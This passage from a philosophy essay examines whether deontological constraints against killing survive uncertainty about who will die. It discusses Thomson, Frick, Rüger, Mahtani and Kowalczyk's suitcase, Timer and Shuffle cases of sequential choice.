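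Thomson accepted that the surgeon may kill one person to save five in a world where organ failure strikes purely at random, and where people make no long-term plans and don't mind others using their bodies. Many rights theorists would find this hard to accept. Suppose that in our world a new infection destroyed organs at random, and that surgeons could save two patients by killing one healthy person. The policy would halve everyone's risk of dying because of the infection, even counting the risk of being killed for their organs. To forbid it, Thomson would have to rely largely on people's horror of being killed that way. This horror matters, but it is a less secure basis for a right than most of the right's defenders want.

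### A lottery that never took place

Some philosophers and economists apply the same reasoning even where nobody drew lots. In a *veil-of-ignorance* argument, we work out what someone should choose for a group if they don't know which member of it they are. Vickrey (1945) and Harsanyi (1953) gave early versions. If A, B and C each had an equal chance of being the person on the footbridge, they would want you to push. On this argument, you should push even in the transparent case, where A has been on the footbridge all along, and the surgeon with two patients should operate.

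Brian Barry and others have objected that a choice people would make in ignorance is irrelevant to a choice they face with full knowledge. The objection is stronger against an imaginary lottery than against Thomson's real one, where the workman who draws the side track had a good chance of drawing the main line. If A never had such a chance, pushing was never in his interest, so you can't justify it to him by saying that it once was. Kowalczyk thinks principles about series of choices can connect what you should do in the opaque case with what you should do in the transparent one, without treating an imaginary lottery as if it had happened.

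Much also depends on whether the veil is compatible with the separateness of persons, the idea behind contractualists' refusal to add up different people's losses. Someone behind the veil weighs a chance of being A against chances of being B and C, much as a person weighs the good and bad outcomes of a gamble in one life. Steuwer argues for a framework to assess how far the veil and the separateness of persons are compatible. A veil that only makes us impartial seems compatible with the separateness of persons, but one that lets B's and C's gains make up for A's loss brings back the weighing that contractualists reject.

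### Contractualists and chances

Scanlon's contractualism requires an agent to justify an act to each person, but the justification might refer either to people's prospects or to their fates. Suppose nine of ten people have a fatal illness that a medicine will cure, and the tenth is healthy but has an allergy that will make the medicine fatal. Nobody can tell who the tenth person is, and the doctor must treat everyone or no one.

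Before treatment, everyone has a nine in ten chance of dying without the medicine and a one in ten chance of dying with it, so everyone has the same objection to withholding it and nobody has a stronger objection to giving it. An *ex ante* contractualist can therefore recommend the medicine without adding up lives or using Scanlon's disputed tie-breaker. The same argument supports pushing in Opaque Footbridge. An *ex post* contractualist asks what each person could say afterwards. The tenth person has died, and each of the other nine would have died without the medicine. Each person's objection again concerns the loss of one life, so the contractualist needs either the tie-breaker or a reason why the ban on killing has an exception here.

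Frick (2015) defends the ex ante approach in *Contractualism and social risk*. In *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, Rüger (2018) describes one of Frick's examples, in which a million children will die of a virus unless the government chooses one of three vaccines.

| Vaccine | What happens | Strongest objection ex ante | Strongest objection ex post |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Every child survives with one paralysed leg | A paralysed leg | A paralysed leg |
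| 2 | Each child has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying and is otherwise unharmed | A 1 in 1,000 risk of death | Death |
| 3 | 1,000 identified children die and the rest are unharmed | Certain death | Death |

If a healthy life is worth 10, a life with one paralysed leg is worth 8, and death is worth 0, then Vaccine 2 gives each child an expected value of 0.999 × 10 = 9.99, compared with 8 for Vaccine 1. Anyone choosing for a single child would pick Vaccine 2, and Frick thinks the same reasoning applies to a million children. An ex post contractualist has to choose Vaccine 1, because under Vaccine 2 some child will almost certainly die, and that child would lose more than any child would lose from a paralysed leg.

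The ex post approach also gives no reason to prefer Vaccine 2 to Vaccine 3. With either vaccine we know that someone will die, but Frick points out that only with Vaccine 3 do we know of particular people that they will die. Nobody can tell those 1,000 victims that Vaccine 3 was in their interest. Rüger notes that Scanlon originally took the ex post approach but has since changed his position, and that he credits Frick's argument.

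Rüger finds the argument seductive but rejects it. Suppose tests have shown which 1,000 children Vaccine 3 cannot help, but a computer failure has destroyed the list. For all anyone knows, each child again has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, so on Frick's approach the vaccine becomes permissible. Now suppose a similar vaccine cannot help a different 1,000 children, who are also unknown. You pick one of the two vaccines at random, and then its list turns up. Rüger thinks it would be arbitrary to switch to the other vaccine, because that would only favour one group of children over another.

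His most troubling case is a choice between one death and many smaller harms. A villain has locked twenty-six hostages in separate glass boxes and makes you choose where he will shoot. If he shoots at the one box made of ordinary glass, the person inside will die. If he shoots at the other twenty-five, their thick glass will deflect the bullets, but splinters will disfigure the hostages and lower each one's well-being from 10 to 9.5. If you refuse to choose, he will kill everyone. When you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, any contractualist will say you should save her, since twenty-five small losses can't outweigh a death.

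When the boxes are opaque, Frick's approach implies the opposite. If the villain shoots at the ordinary box, each hostage has an expected well-being of 25/26 × 10, or about 9.62. If he shoots at the others, it is 1/26 × 10 + 25/26 × 9.5, or about 9.52. Rüger sees no reason why painting over the glass should make it right to let someone die. A defender of Frick can say that people do run small risks of death to avoid lesser harms, and that each hostage would choose to run this one. But contractualism attracted many people because it protects individuals from being sacrificed for small benefits to others, and Frick's version protects Zeta only when the boxes are transparent.

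### Looking inside the suitcase

Anyone who defends a difference between the opaque and transparent cases must say what counts as knowing who someone is. Hare's explanation depends on knowing a good deal about people's lives. Setiya objects, in a passage Kowalczyk quotes, that you still must not push in the transparent case if the people are perfect duplicates, or if you have just met them and know nothing about them. This seems right, since nobody thinks that a person's having an identical twin makes it more permissible to push them off a footbridge.

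Setiya's own explanation depends on personal acquaintance. He thinks it can be rational to respond more strongly to the facts that give you a reason than to the mere fact that you have one. When the suitcase is shut, you know there is somebody inside whose life gives you a reason not to push. When you face the person, you are acquainted with the life itself, even if you couldn't describe it. Setiya concludes that a theory of rights must be partly a theory of personal acquaintance.

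It is hard to say how much acquaintance with a person is enough to make pushing wrong. Suppose the lid of the upper suitcase has opened enough for you to see a hand. You can't tell whether it belongs to A, B or C, so each of them still has a one in three chance of dying if you push. But you can now see part of a particular person. It is hard to believe that seeing a hand could make pushing wrong, and no easier to believe that reading "A" on a label could, if you have never met A and the name means nothing to you.

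What the people in the suitcases know may also matter. Crummett and Swenson think only the agent's information counts. But suppose the person on the footbridge can tell from the wind where they are, and shouts through the lid that you must not push. You still don't know who it is, and you could have predicted that anyone in that position would object. If Thomson is right about the workmen, the shout changes nothing. But if you push after hearing it, you can no longer say that everyone involved would agree.

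If it is right to push when you don't know who will die, you could apparently turn a forbidden killing into a required one by choosing not to find out. A natural reply is that people's prospects depend on the best information available, not on what you have bothered to learn. This reply rules out deliberate ignorance, but it requires a way to decide when information is available. In a variant of the vaccine case, a very expensive test could identify the doomed children. Frick thinks that the government may skip the test and use the vaccine, because it can tell each child that there are justifiable limits on what it should spend. That is reasonable as a claim about public money, but it also means that if the test becomes cheap, using the vaccine without it may become wrong, although the vaccine will kill or save exactly the same children.

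Not knowing who will die doesn't by itself excuse a killing. Crummett and Swenson report Huemer's example of someone who ties up a family of five where wolves roam, expecting the wolves to eat one or two of them. The person who tied them up is no less guilty for not knowing which. An ex-ante deontologist can agree, because being tied up improves nobody's chances of survival.

Huemer used the wolves in an argument against banning guns. A ban will leave some people unable to defend themselves, and he thinks the government wrongs them even if it can't know who they are. Crummett and Swenson reply that if a ban saved lives overall, it could make each person safer relative to what the government knows, and in that case it would not violate anyone's right to security. But Huemer also describes a woman who tries to buy a gun because of her violent husband. She is like a workman who always works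 alone. Once the shopkeeper knows her situation, he can't tell her that the ban improves her chances. Crummett and Swenson accept that the law should provide for special circumstances where feasible. It is harder to say what the government owes a woman in the same danger who never comes to the shop.

### Whose chances improve?

Whether pushing improves everyone's prospects seems to depend on how you describe the people involved. Pushing gives A, B and C each a better chance of survival, but it means certain death for the person whose hand you see, and that person is A, B or C. The same problem arises without the hand, because you can always refer to "the person on the footbridge".

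Mahtani (2017), in *The ex ante pareto principle*, argues that a person's prospects can depend on how we designate that person. She gives an example in *Frege’s Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* (2020). Penelope, a doctor, is expecting two patients, Alice and Belinda. A receptionist tells her that a Ms Smith has arrived and that a Ms Jones will be late. Penelope knows that these are her two patients, but not which is which, and thinks the two possibilities equally likely. She has one dose of medicine, which she can give to whoever came first or split between the two. A full dose gives a patient a well-being of 10, half a dose 4, and no dose 0.

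| Patient, as Penelope describes her | Full dose to the first arrival | Half a dose each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alice | ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5 | 4 |
| Belinda | ½ × 0 + ½ × 10 = 5 | 4 |
| Ms Smith | 10 | 4 |
| Ms Jones | 0 | 4 |

Giving the full dose to the first arrival is better for both Alice and Belinda, but splitting it is better for Ms Jones, who is one of them. Mahtani argues that privileging any set of descriptions, such as the first names, is already a moral choice, whereas Ex-Ante Pareto was appealing because it required only concern for each person. She also shows that rival descriptions are easy to find. If you don't know how a coin under the sofa landed, you can describe someone as "Chris if it landed heads and Dom if it landed tails".

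Mahtani considers two ways to repair the principle. The first counts an option as better for everyone if it is better under *some* suitable set of descriptions, but this turns the principle into a version of utilitarianism. She therefore prefers the second, which requires the option to be better under *every* suitable set. In the suitcase case, pushing is better for A, B and C but worse for the person on the footbridge, so it doesn't meet the stricter requirement, and Ex-Ante Pareto gives you no reason to push. The stricter principle can never favour an option that is certain to leave somebody worse off, because we can always describe that person as "whoever loses".

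This result would please ex-post deontologists, but it seems to rule out too much. The stricter reading also removes one of the usual justifications for a fair lottery. If Penelope tosses a coin for the full dose, Alice and Belinda each get a better prospect than half a dose would give them, but the person described as "the loser" does not. Bovens objects in *The Reflection Principle and the Ex-Ante Pareto Principle* (2024) that Mahtani's solution would prevent us from defending randomisation as a fair way to allocate things.

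Kowalczyk is not very troubled by the puzzle. He notes that logicians know a similar puzzle about belief, and he expects a similar solution to work for both. He also points out that we can measure prospects by objective chances, meaning how likely an event really is, not how likely it looks to someone with limited information. If a physically random machine is about to shuffle the suitcases, A has a one in three chance of ending up on the footbridge whatever anyone calls him. Steuwer takes a related approach to contractualism in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, arguing that we should discount people's complaints by objective risk and not by mere ignorance. This would explain why losing a list of doomed children makes no difference, since their chances were never good.

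Rüger doubts that such chances exist, and thinks a moral theory is less attractive if it depends on them. Objective chances also wouldn't justify pushing in Opaque Footbridge as Kowalczyk first describes it. The shuffle is already over, so the person on the footbridge has no objective chance of being anywhere else. On this approach, you could commit yourself, just before the shuffle, to pushing, but you couldn't decide to push just after it, even though you would know no more about who was going to die.

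## Do the verdicts hold together over a series of choices?

An ex-ante deontologist will topple a suitcase with a person inside off a footbridge if nobody knows who the person is, but not if everybody knows. Each verdict may be defensible by itself, but Kowalczyk argues that they conflict if a rescuer learns halfway through a rescue who is on the footbridge.

### Starting to push, then stopping

In Case One, A, B and C are in their shuffled suitcases at 12:00, two on the track and one on the footbridge. The trolley won't arrive until 13:15. You can walk away now or start pushing the lever, which is so rusty that it will topple the upper suitcase only if you start now and keep pushing until the trolley comes. By 13:00 all three people will have peeked out, so everyone will know who is where. If you stop pushing then, the person on the footbridge will see you, realize how close they came to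 death, and suffer mild trauma.

| What you do | Who dies | Who survives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Walk away at 12:00 | The two on the track | The one on the footbridge, unharmed |
| Push until 13:15 | The one on the footbridge | The two on the track, unharmed |
| Push, then stop at 13:00 | The two on the track | The one on the footbridge, with mild trauma |

At 12:00, pushing would cut each person's chance of death from two thirds to one third, so an ex-ante deontologist starts to push. At 13:00 he sees that A, say, is on the footbridge. Pushing is no longer in A's interest, so the constraint applies again and he stops. B and C die, as they would have if he had walked away, and A suffers the trauma for nothing, although he could have predicted at 12:00 that someone would.

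He has violated *Sequential Pareto*, which forbids a course of action if another available course is certain to end the same way except that someone is better off. Believers in constraints have little reason to reject the principle here, because someone who walks away kills nobody and uses nobody, and the same two people die.

The compromise views of Hare and Setiya do only slightly better. Hare's view requires you to start pushing and permits you to stop, while Setiya's permits you to start and requires you to stop. Both also permit some course that traumatizes nobody, but Kowalczyk still objects that they permit you to start and then stop.

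The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) adds in *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases* that an ex-ante deontologist would have reason at 12:00 to force himself to keep pushing after 13:00, since that is better for everyone. He would be arranging to do something he knows he will consider wrong when he does it.

### Planning around your own refusal

The ex-ante deontologist in Case One seems to make a simple mistake. He takes the first step of the plan that looks best at 12:00 without asking whether he will carry out the rest. Decision theorists call this *naive choice*. In *sophisticated choice*, you first work out what you will do later, treat that as fixed, and then choose among the options that remain.

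A sophisticated ex-ante deontologist knows at 12:00 that he would stop at 13:00. If he starts pushing, each person has a two-thirds chance of death and a one-third chance of mild trauma. If he walks away, each has the same chance of death and a one-third chance of surviving unharmed. He therefore walks away, which avoids needless trauma.

Kowalczyk replies with Case Two. The lever is now well oiled, but you can't leave before 13:00. You can topple the suitcase at 12:00, or wait until everyone has peeked out and decide at 13:00. If you push at 12:00 rather than at 13:00, the two survivors will suffer mild trauma from listening to the victim's screams for an extra hour.

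Judged at 12:00, the best course for everyone is to wait and push at 13:00. But the sophisticated ex-ante deontologist knows that if he waits, he will see who is on the footbridge and refuse to push. Waiting would therefore give each person a two-thirds chance of death, while pushing at 12:00 would give each a one-third chance of death and a two-thirds chance of trauma. So he pushes at 12:00. The same person dies as if he had waited and pushed at 13:00, but the other two suffer trauma that waiting and then pushing would have spared them.

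The trauma needn't be very mild. If an unharmed life is worth 1, death is worth 0, and the trauma is a loss of *t*, then pushing at 12:00 gives each person an expected value of ⅔(1 − *t*), and waiting gives them ⅓. Pushing at 12:00 is therefore better for everyone whenever *t* is less than ½. So he would impose a harm almost half as bad as death on both survivors, just to prevent himself from refusing later.

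He also makes others worse off in order to avoid information. It can be rational to avoid information that is likely to mislead you, but here he would only learn the truth about who is where. Hare says that a better-informed self need not give good advice to a self who knows less, because knowing more about people makes their lives harder to compare. Kowalczyk answers that this might explain why you wouldn't defer to your better-informed later self, but not why you would accept a loss to avoid becoming better informed.

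A follower of Hare has nearly the same problem in Case Two. Suppose he would toss a coin at 13:00 to decide between two permissible options. Each person then has a one in two chance of death if he waits and a one in three chance if he pushes at 12:00, so he should push at 12:00. On Setiya's view he may push at 12:00 but doesn't have to.

An ex-ante deontologist might object that waiting and then pushing isn't available to him, since his conscience will prevent it. Kowalczyk replies that nothing outside the deontologist prevents it. Gustafsson (2021) makes the same point about a different theory in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*. If your theory is the only reason you wouldn't carry out a plan, you can't defend the theory by saying that you wouldn't carry it out.

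A better objection is that the course in question includes a wrongful killing. Perhaps Sequential Pareto should compare a course only with others that violate nobody's rights. This restriction would not help the ex-ante deontologist in Case One, where the better course is to walk away, but it would in Case Two. However, he kills the same person whichever time he pushes, so he would have to justify the screaming to the two survivors by saying that it allowed him to kill their companion before learning who it was.

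One might also object that pushing at 12:00 was never in everyone's interest, because better information was about to become available. Kowalczyk therefore describes a version in which that information doesn't yet exist at 12:00. A random mechanism will shuffle the suitcases between 12:00 and 13:00, and at 12:00 you can either commit to pushing at 13:00 or leave the decision open.

### Keeping to the plan

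*Resolute choice* means carrying out the plan that was best when you made it, even if you would not choose it now. A resolute ex-ante deontologist keeps pushing in Case One. In Case Two he waits, sees A on the footbridge, and pushes anyway, because at 12:00 this plan was best for everyone. He never harms anyone pointlessly and has no reason to avoid information. Thomson's exception for workmen who draw lots is a view of this kind.

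The drawback is that what you may do now depends on the past. Kowalczyk imagines that in 1990 you predicted that in 2020 you would see A, B and C in a transparent footbridge case. If you didn't predict who would be on the footbridge, pushing in 2020 was in everyone's interest in 1990, so you should push. If you did predict it, you must not. It is hard to believe that A's life could depend on how detailed your prediction was thirty years earlier.

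A defender could reply that people's chances should be objective and not depend on what you knew. Your prophecy would then make no difference, but a random event in 1990 still would if it determined who ended up on the footbridge.

It is also unclear how far back to look. Gustafsson argues that choosing any particular past moment is arbitrary, because we could always choose an earlier one. If we choose the first moment at which the agent could think about the matter, different agents can have different starting points. Suppose one person starts pushing at 12:00 in Case One, and a colleague who has only just heard of the case takes over at 13:00. Pushing has not been in everyone's interest at any time since the colleague heard of the case, so he stops, and together they traumatize A for nothing. Going back to the beginning of time would give everyone the same starting point, but it isn't clear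 that people had any prospects before it was settled that they would exist.

Looking far enough back also undermines the verdicts that make people believe in constraints. Perhaps it was once in everyone's interest that you would push this particular man off this particular bridge. If so, your confidence that you must not push him is misplaced. Bentham's Bulldog goes further and argues that if you committed today to acting as a consequentialist whenever you had to choose between killing and letting die, everyone's prospects would improve, so deontologists should commit to becoming consequentialists. That seems too quick, because people already differ in ways that affect their chances. Thomson's healthy patients, for example, had nothing to gain from a policy of taking organs.

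Bentham's Bulldog also asks what you should do if you can't remember whether you made such a commitment. Suppose the victim's death will be painful if you did and painless if you didn't. The resolute view permits only the painful killing. That looks perverse, though what we may do to someone often depends on history in this way. A surgeon may perform a painful operation on a patient who agreed to it, but not a painless one on a patient who refused. Resolute ex-ante deontology is odd because nobody in the suitcases agreed to anything, so the killing has to be justified by their past prospects rather than by their consent.

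### Pressing one button at a time

An ex-post deontologist avoids all these problems by refusing to push whether or not anyone knows who is on the footbridge. Hare argues against this view by dividing the push into acts that each affect one person. He thinks it is fine to act in an individual's expected interests, and that many such acts can add up to an act that affects a group.

Kowalczyk's version, Two Opaque Tracks, has a second track beside the first. Each track has a trolley heading for two suitcases, with a third suitcase on a footbridge above. A, B and C are in the suitcases around the first track, shuffled as before, and the suitcases around the second are full of sand. Button *a* moves A to the corresponding position around the second track, and buttons *b* and *c* do the same for B and C. If you press any button, the upper suitcase at the second track, whatever it contains, falls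 and stops the trolley there.

Pressing just *a* means that A will die only if A was on the footbridge, so A's chance of death falls from two thirds to one third. Nothing changes for B or C. The other two buttons do the same for B and C respectively, so Hare concludes that you should press each button whether or not you press the others. But pressing all three has the same outcome as pushing the lever in the original case.

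Kowalczyk thinks this argument fails as it stands, because whether you should press *a* may depend on what you will do next. Suppose you know that you will press *b* and *c* if you press *a*, and will otherwise press nothing. Then at the first button you are in effect deciding whether to push the lever, which an ex-post deontologist thinks you must not do. Insisting that you should press *a* regardless assumes that the ex-post deontologist is wrong.

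His verdicts about the buttons still form a deontic cycle if he accepts *One-Person Ex-Ante Pareto*. Under this principle, when your choice affects exactly one person, you should choose the option with the best prospects for that person, if there is one. It implies that you should press *a* rather than nothing, *a* and *b* rather than just *a*, and all three rather than just *a* and *b*. But he thinks you should press nothing rather than all three.

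### The Timer Case

He might not mind the cycle if he never had to choose among all the options, but in the Timer Case he has to. A timer now controls who moves to the second track, and every half hour you have a chance to stop it. If you stop it at the start, whoever survives will suffer mild trauma.

| When you stop the timer | Who moves | Chance of death for A, B and C | Expected deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
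| 12:00 | Nobody | ⅔, ⅔, ⅔ (the survivor suffers trauma) | 2 |
| 12:30 | A, B and C | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 1 |
| 13:00 | A and B | ⅓, ⅓, ⅔ | 4/3 |
| 13:30 | A | ⅓, ⅔, ⅔ | 5/3 |
| Never | Nobody | ⅔, ⅔, ⅔ | 2 |

The argument works backward from the last choice:

1. At 13:30, stopping the timer halves A's chance of death and affects nobody else, so you should stop it.
2. At 13:00, you expect to stop it at 13:30 if you don't stop it now. Stopping now halves B's chance of death and affects nobody else, so you should stop it now.
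3. At 12:30, you expect to stop it at 13:00 if you don't stop it now. Stopping now halves C's chance of death and affects nobody else, so you should stop it now.
4. At 12:00, you expect to stop it at 12:30 if you don't stop it now. You are therefore choosing between moving nobody and moving everybody, which is like choosing whether to push the lever in Opaque Footbridge. An ex-post deontologist must stop the timer now.

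Two people die and the third suffers the trauma. If he had never touched the timer, the same two people would have died and nobody would have suffered it. So the ex-post deontologist also violates Sequential Pareto.

Planning ahead doesn't help him, because the argument already assumes that he plans ahead. Sticking to a plan helps only if he sometimes acts against the interests of the one person his choice affects. If he plans to stop the timer at 13:00, for example, he has to let 12:30 pass, which doubles C's risk without benefiting anyone else.

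### Which premise could a defender of constraints deny?

Besides the verdict on Opaque Footbridge, the argument relies on One-Person Ex-Ante Pareto, Sequential Pareto, and the assumption that if you have acted permissibly so far, you expect to keep doing so.

Kowalczyk doesn't defend the assumption about your future conduct at length, but it is modest, since it doesn't require you to predict what you would do after acting wrongly. People do doubt their future conduct, and someone who expected to ignore the timer all afternoon could let 12:00 pass without worrying. But he would avoid a bad result only by counting on himself to wrong A at 13:30, and a theory shouldn't depend on its followers expecting to disobey it.

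Denying One-Person Ex-Ante Pareto looks more promising at first, since people can have rights against even beneficial treatment. A Jehovah's Witness, for example, may refuse a blood transfusion that would save her life. Kowalczyk answers that losing control over one's own life is itself a harm, and that if the harm is great enough, the transfusion isn't better for her. In any case, nobody in the Timer Case has refused. An ex-post deontologist can say he is acting out of concern for A when he won't push A off an open footbridge, but not when he won't halve A's risk of death. Kowalczyk accuses him of "causal fetishism", meaning he cares more about how a death comes about than about the person who might die.

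Someone who objects to killing as a means can also deny that moving all three people is like pushing the lever. Suppose C turns out to have been on the footbridge. In Opaque Footbridge, A and B survive only because C falls. At the two tracks, if you had moved only A and B, a suitcase of sand would have fallen and saved them both, and C would have survived too. You moved C only to improve C's own chances, so C's death is more like a patient's death in a risky operation than a sacrifice. If that is right, the ex-post deontologist can let 12:00 pass and stop the timer at 12:30 without anyone suffering for nothing.

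This reply fits the means principle well, but Bentham's Bulldog raises a difficulty for it. If you may press three buttons, it seems you may also press a single button that lowers a stick onto all three. If that is the only button you have, you can't leave C behind, and A and B again live only because C falls. So the defender would have to permit pressing the three buttons by hand but forbid pressing them with the stick.

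He could also point out that letting a timer run at 12:00 is not killing anyone. Johnson, who thinks constraints concern what the agent does now, might say that the constraint does not apply until 12:30. But the agent knows at 12:00 that if he waits he will move all three people, and someone who thinks moving them would be a wrongful killing can hardly ignore it just because it is half an hour away.

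The remaining option is to deny that Sequential Pareto governs single choices. In *Aggregation and Reductio*, Wu distinguishes two ways of choosing over time. On the Immediate Perspective, you compare the effects of your current options, including their effects on your later options. On the Planning Perspective, you compare whole series of choices by their final outcomes and pick one of the best. Wu argues that trouble arises when people expect both perspectives to govern the same case.

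In one of Wu's examples, you like coffee and tea in such different ways that adding a dollar to either one doesn't make you prefer it. You choose one drink each day, and a dollar comes with the coffee on Monday and with the tea on Tuesday. Either choice is reasonable on each day. But if you choose tea on Monday and coffee on Tuesday, you end up with the same two drinks as if you had made the opposite choices, and two dollars less. Most people wouldn't conclude that you must secretly prefer one drink.

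If Wu is right, Kowalczyk's cases may show only that constraints, like many ordinary preferences, can't satisfy both perspectives. Still, losing two dollars of your own is not like traumatizing someone else. Wu also suggests that the Immediate Perspective may suit cases where each choice affects different people, and the Planning Perspective cases where you affect the same people repeatedly. The last three choices in the Timer Case each affect different people, but in Case One the same three people are at stake at 12:00 and 13:00. In Case One, then, Wu's suggestion would favor resolute choice, which depends on the past.

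### The Shuffle Case

All these cases involve not knowing who will die. A deontologist might therefore give up acting on people's chances and permit a killing only when the outcome is certain to be better for someone and worse for nobody. Kowalczyk calls this *minimally Paretian deontology*. It would let you kill someone who is going to die anyway if that saves another person.

In the Shuffle Case, everyone can see who is where. A is on the footbridge first, then B, then C, then briefly A again, and the other two are always on the track. On the hour, starting at 10:00, you can leave, which stops the shuffle and lets the trolley kill the two on the track. On the half hour, you can press a button that topples whoever is on the footbridge. If you leave at 10:00, A will survive but suffer mild trauma.

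| Option | What happens | Why you should choose the next option instead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (a) Wait until the end | B and C die | (b) saves B, and C dies either way |
| (b) Push at 12:30 | You kill C | (c) kills nobody |
| (c) Leave at 12:00 | A and B die | (d) saves A, and B dies either way |
| (d) Push at 11:30 | You kill B | (e) kills nobody |
| (e) Leave at 11:00 | A and C die | (f) saves C, and A dies either way |
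| (f) Push at 10:30 | You kill A | (g) kills nobody |
| (g) Leave at 10:00 | B and C die, and A suffers trauma | (a) spares A the trauma, and B and C die either way |

The last row leads back to the first, so the verdicts form a cycle. Reasoning backward has the same effect as in the Timer Case. At 12:30 you should push, because C is doomed and pushing saves B. At 12:00 you therefore expect to kill C if you wait, so you should leave. At 11:30 you expect to leave at 12:00, in which case A and B would die, so you should push B, who is doomed, to save A. At 11:00 you should leave to avoid killing B, at 10:30 you should push A to save C, and at 10:00 you should leave to avoid killing A. Leaving at 10:00 traumatizes A, though if you had waited, B and C would have died and A would have been unharmed.

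A deontologist can most easily deny the verdict that you may kill a doomed person to save someone else. Many people think a surgeon may not take the heart of a patient with an hour to live, even to save another patient. If the same is true of C at 12:30, you should never push anyone, and waiting is permissible. But C loses nothing by the push and B would live, so the deontologist would then forbid killing even in the one remaining case where it seemed compatible with everyone's interests. Kowalczyk concludes that constraints conflict with acting in everyone's interest even when there is no uncertainty.

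One could also say that waiting at 12:00 isn't a killing, and that by 12:30 the killing has become permissible. This would break the chain, but C would have survived if you had left at 12:00. If you may wait half an hour until C is doomed and then push, the constraint gives C very little protection.

### Cycles in ordinary morality

Before Kowalczyk, Tim Willenken had argued in *Deontic Cycling and the Structure of Commonsense Morality* (2012) that just about anything we would recognize as common-sense morality contains such deontic cycles. If so, agent-relative consequentialists like Portmore can't reproduce all of its verdicts, because a ranking can't place one act both above and below another. Willenken also thought we must give up either common-sense morality or the very plausible idea that a rational person's reasons never form a cycle.

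Other philosophers replied that the cycles come from how Willenken describes the cases. *Action Individuation and Deontic Cycling* (2012) argues that they appear only on an unusual way of dividing what people do into separate acts. Simkulet (2014), in *The Deontic Cycling Problem*, attributes them to incomplete descriptions. Neither reply obviously works against the Shuffle Case, whose description covers every person, time and effect that seems to matter. The backward argument relies only on the two things you can do at each moment, so it doesn't matter if someone objects that "wait until 12:30 and then push" is a series of acts rather than a single act.

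A cycle can arise even without timers. Bentham's Bulldog imagines a train about to dump toxic sludge on five people, with one person on a bridge above. You can push the one, who will die painlessly and save the five. You can do nothing. Or you can let the sludge fall and, after everyone's memories have been wiped, give all six people a medicine that cures the five and kills the one painfully. By then nobody will know who needs it. Many ex-post deontologists would want to permit the medicine, just as most people would let a doctor give ten patients a drug that nine need and that will kill the tenth. But pushing is better than the medicine for the one who dies and equally good for the rest, and these deontologists think doing nothing is better than pushing.

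They might say that pushing becomes permissible when you could otherwise give the medicine. Bentham's Bulldog objects that a medicine you aren't going to use shouldn't affect whether you may push, and describes a case where you must throw the medicine away before you can reach the bridge. You can then only push or do nothing, so pushing is no longer permissible by the time you can do it. An ex-post deontologist could instead object to giving the medicine, but that would be hard to justify to the nine patients.

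A reader of the blog post *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases* objected that deontologists knowingly accept making people "worse off in expectation", an objection that also bears on Kowalczyk's argument. This is a fair answer to someone who merely points out that refusing to push is worse for A, B and C. But it doesn't answer Case One, because pushing and then stopping doesn't protect any right that walking away would have violated.

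On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases* said that the case for firm rules depends on trust, coordination and our tendency to reason in our own favour, and that the suitcase example tests none of these. Bentham's Bulldog replied that following rules for their good effects is a kind of consequentialism, and agreed with it. Another commenter doubted that anyone could ever face these cases. That doubt matters little if the cases test whether a set of principles is consistent, though it might comfort someone who only wants principles to live by.

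### Contractualists who judge by prospects

An ex ante contractualist has the same problem in Case One if he also accepts Scanlon's ban on killing people because they are useful. At 12:00 each person's objection to his walking away is stronger than anyone's objection to his pushing, so he starts pushing. At 13:00 A can object to being killed, and the ban gives A's objection priority over B's and C's, so he stops.

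Kowalczyk compares the "decomposition test" in Frick's version of contractualism to sophisticated choice. If the test works the same way, someone following Frick's theory would not start pushing in Case One but would push early in Case Two. Keeping to the earlier plan is no easier for contractualists, since Kowalczyk notes that Gustafsson has raised the same worry about resolute versions of Scanlon's theory, that they undermine our intuitions.

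The same trouble can arise without a ban on killing. In Rüger's example of the twenty-six hostages, an ex ante contractualist chooses the box of ordinary glass while paint hides who is in each box, but chooses to save Zeta once he can see inside. Suppose the villain asks for a choice now, but will wipe the paint off in an hour and let the contractualist change his mind if every hostage first receives a small cut. He chooses the ordinary box, sees Zeta, and changes his mind. Every hostage is cut, which would not have happened if he had chosen the other boxes at the start.

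Limits on adding up losses cause a related problem even when nothing is uncertain. Many philosophers would let a large number of lost arms outweigh a life, and a large number of lost fingers outweigh an arm, but no number of fingers outweigh a life. Wu applies such a view to three days of rescues:

| Day | First option | Second option |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monday | Save 2 lives | Save 40 arms |
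| Tuesday | Save 80 arms | Save 1,600 fingers |
| Wednesday | Save 3,200 fingers | Save 1 life |

If twenty arms outweigh a life and twenty fingers outweigh an arm, you should choose the second option every day. In total, you will have saved one life, 40 arms and 1,600 fingers, half as many of each as the first options would have saved. This doesn't violate Sequential Pareto, because the first options would have saved different people and left those you saved worse off. But in a single choice between the two totals, the verdict would surely favor the larger one. Wu defends the view by saying that on Monday only the people you could save that day give you reasons to act, though that is hard to keep in mind when you know what you will do on Tuesday and Wednesday.

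### Does consequentialism escape?

A consequentialist who counts deaths and gives some weight to the trauma has no difficulty with any of Kowalczyk's cases. He keeps pushing in Case One, waits and pushes at 13:00 in Case Two, and stops the timer at 12:30. In the Shuffle Case he topples someone, and doesn't mind whom. Learning someone's name never changes his choice, so he has no reason to abandon a plan or avoid information. Wu points out that if your choices between pairs of options form a consistent ranking, and there are finitely many choices to make, then naive, sophisticated and resolute choice permit the same courses of action. But the consequentialist also has to topple A in full view of everyone, which is what most people wanted constraints to prevent.

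Kowalczyk recommends permissivism, but some views without constraints can also give conflicting verdicts over a series of choices. Scheffler's prerogative lets people do less than the best when the best would cost them too much. Wu imagines that you can repeatedly give up a tiny fraction of a dollar so that a stranger gains a whole one. It seems you may refuse on any single occasion. But if you refuse every time, you keep one dollar while a vast number of strangers each go without one, and if you faced those same stakes in a single choice, you would have to give up the dollar.

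Consequentialists who judge by prospects can also reverse their verdicts. *Prioritarians* hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. We can represent this by adding up the square roots of people's well-being, so that an extra unit counts for less the better off someone is. *Ex-ante* prioritarians take the square root of each person's expected well-being, not of the well-being they end up with. Gustafsson proves that ex-ante prioritarianism has a problem like the one below, whichever formula it uses to favour the worse off.

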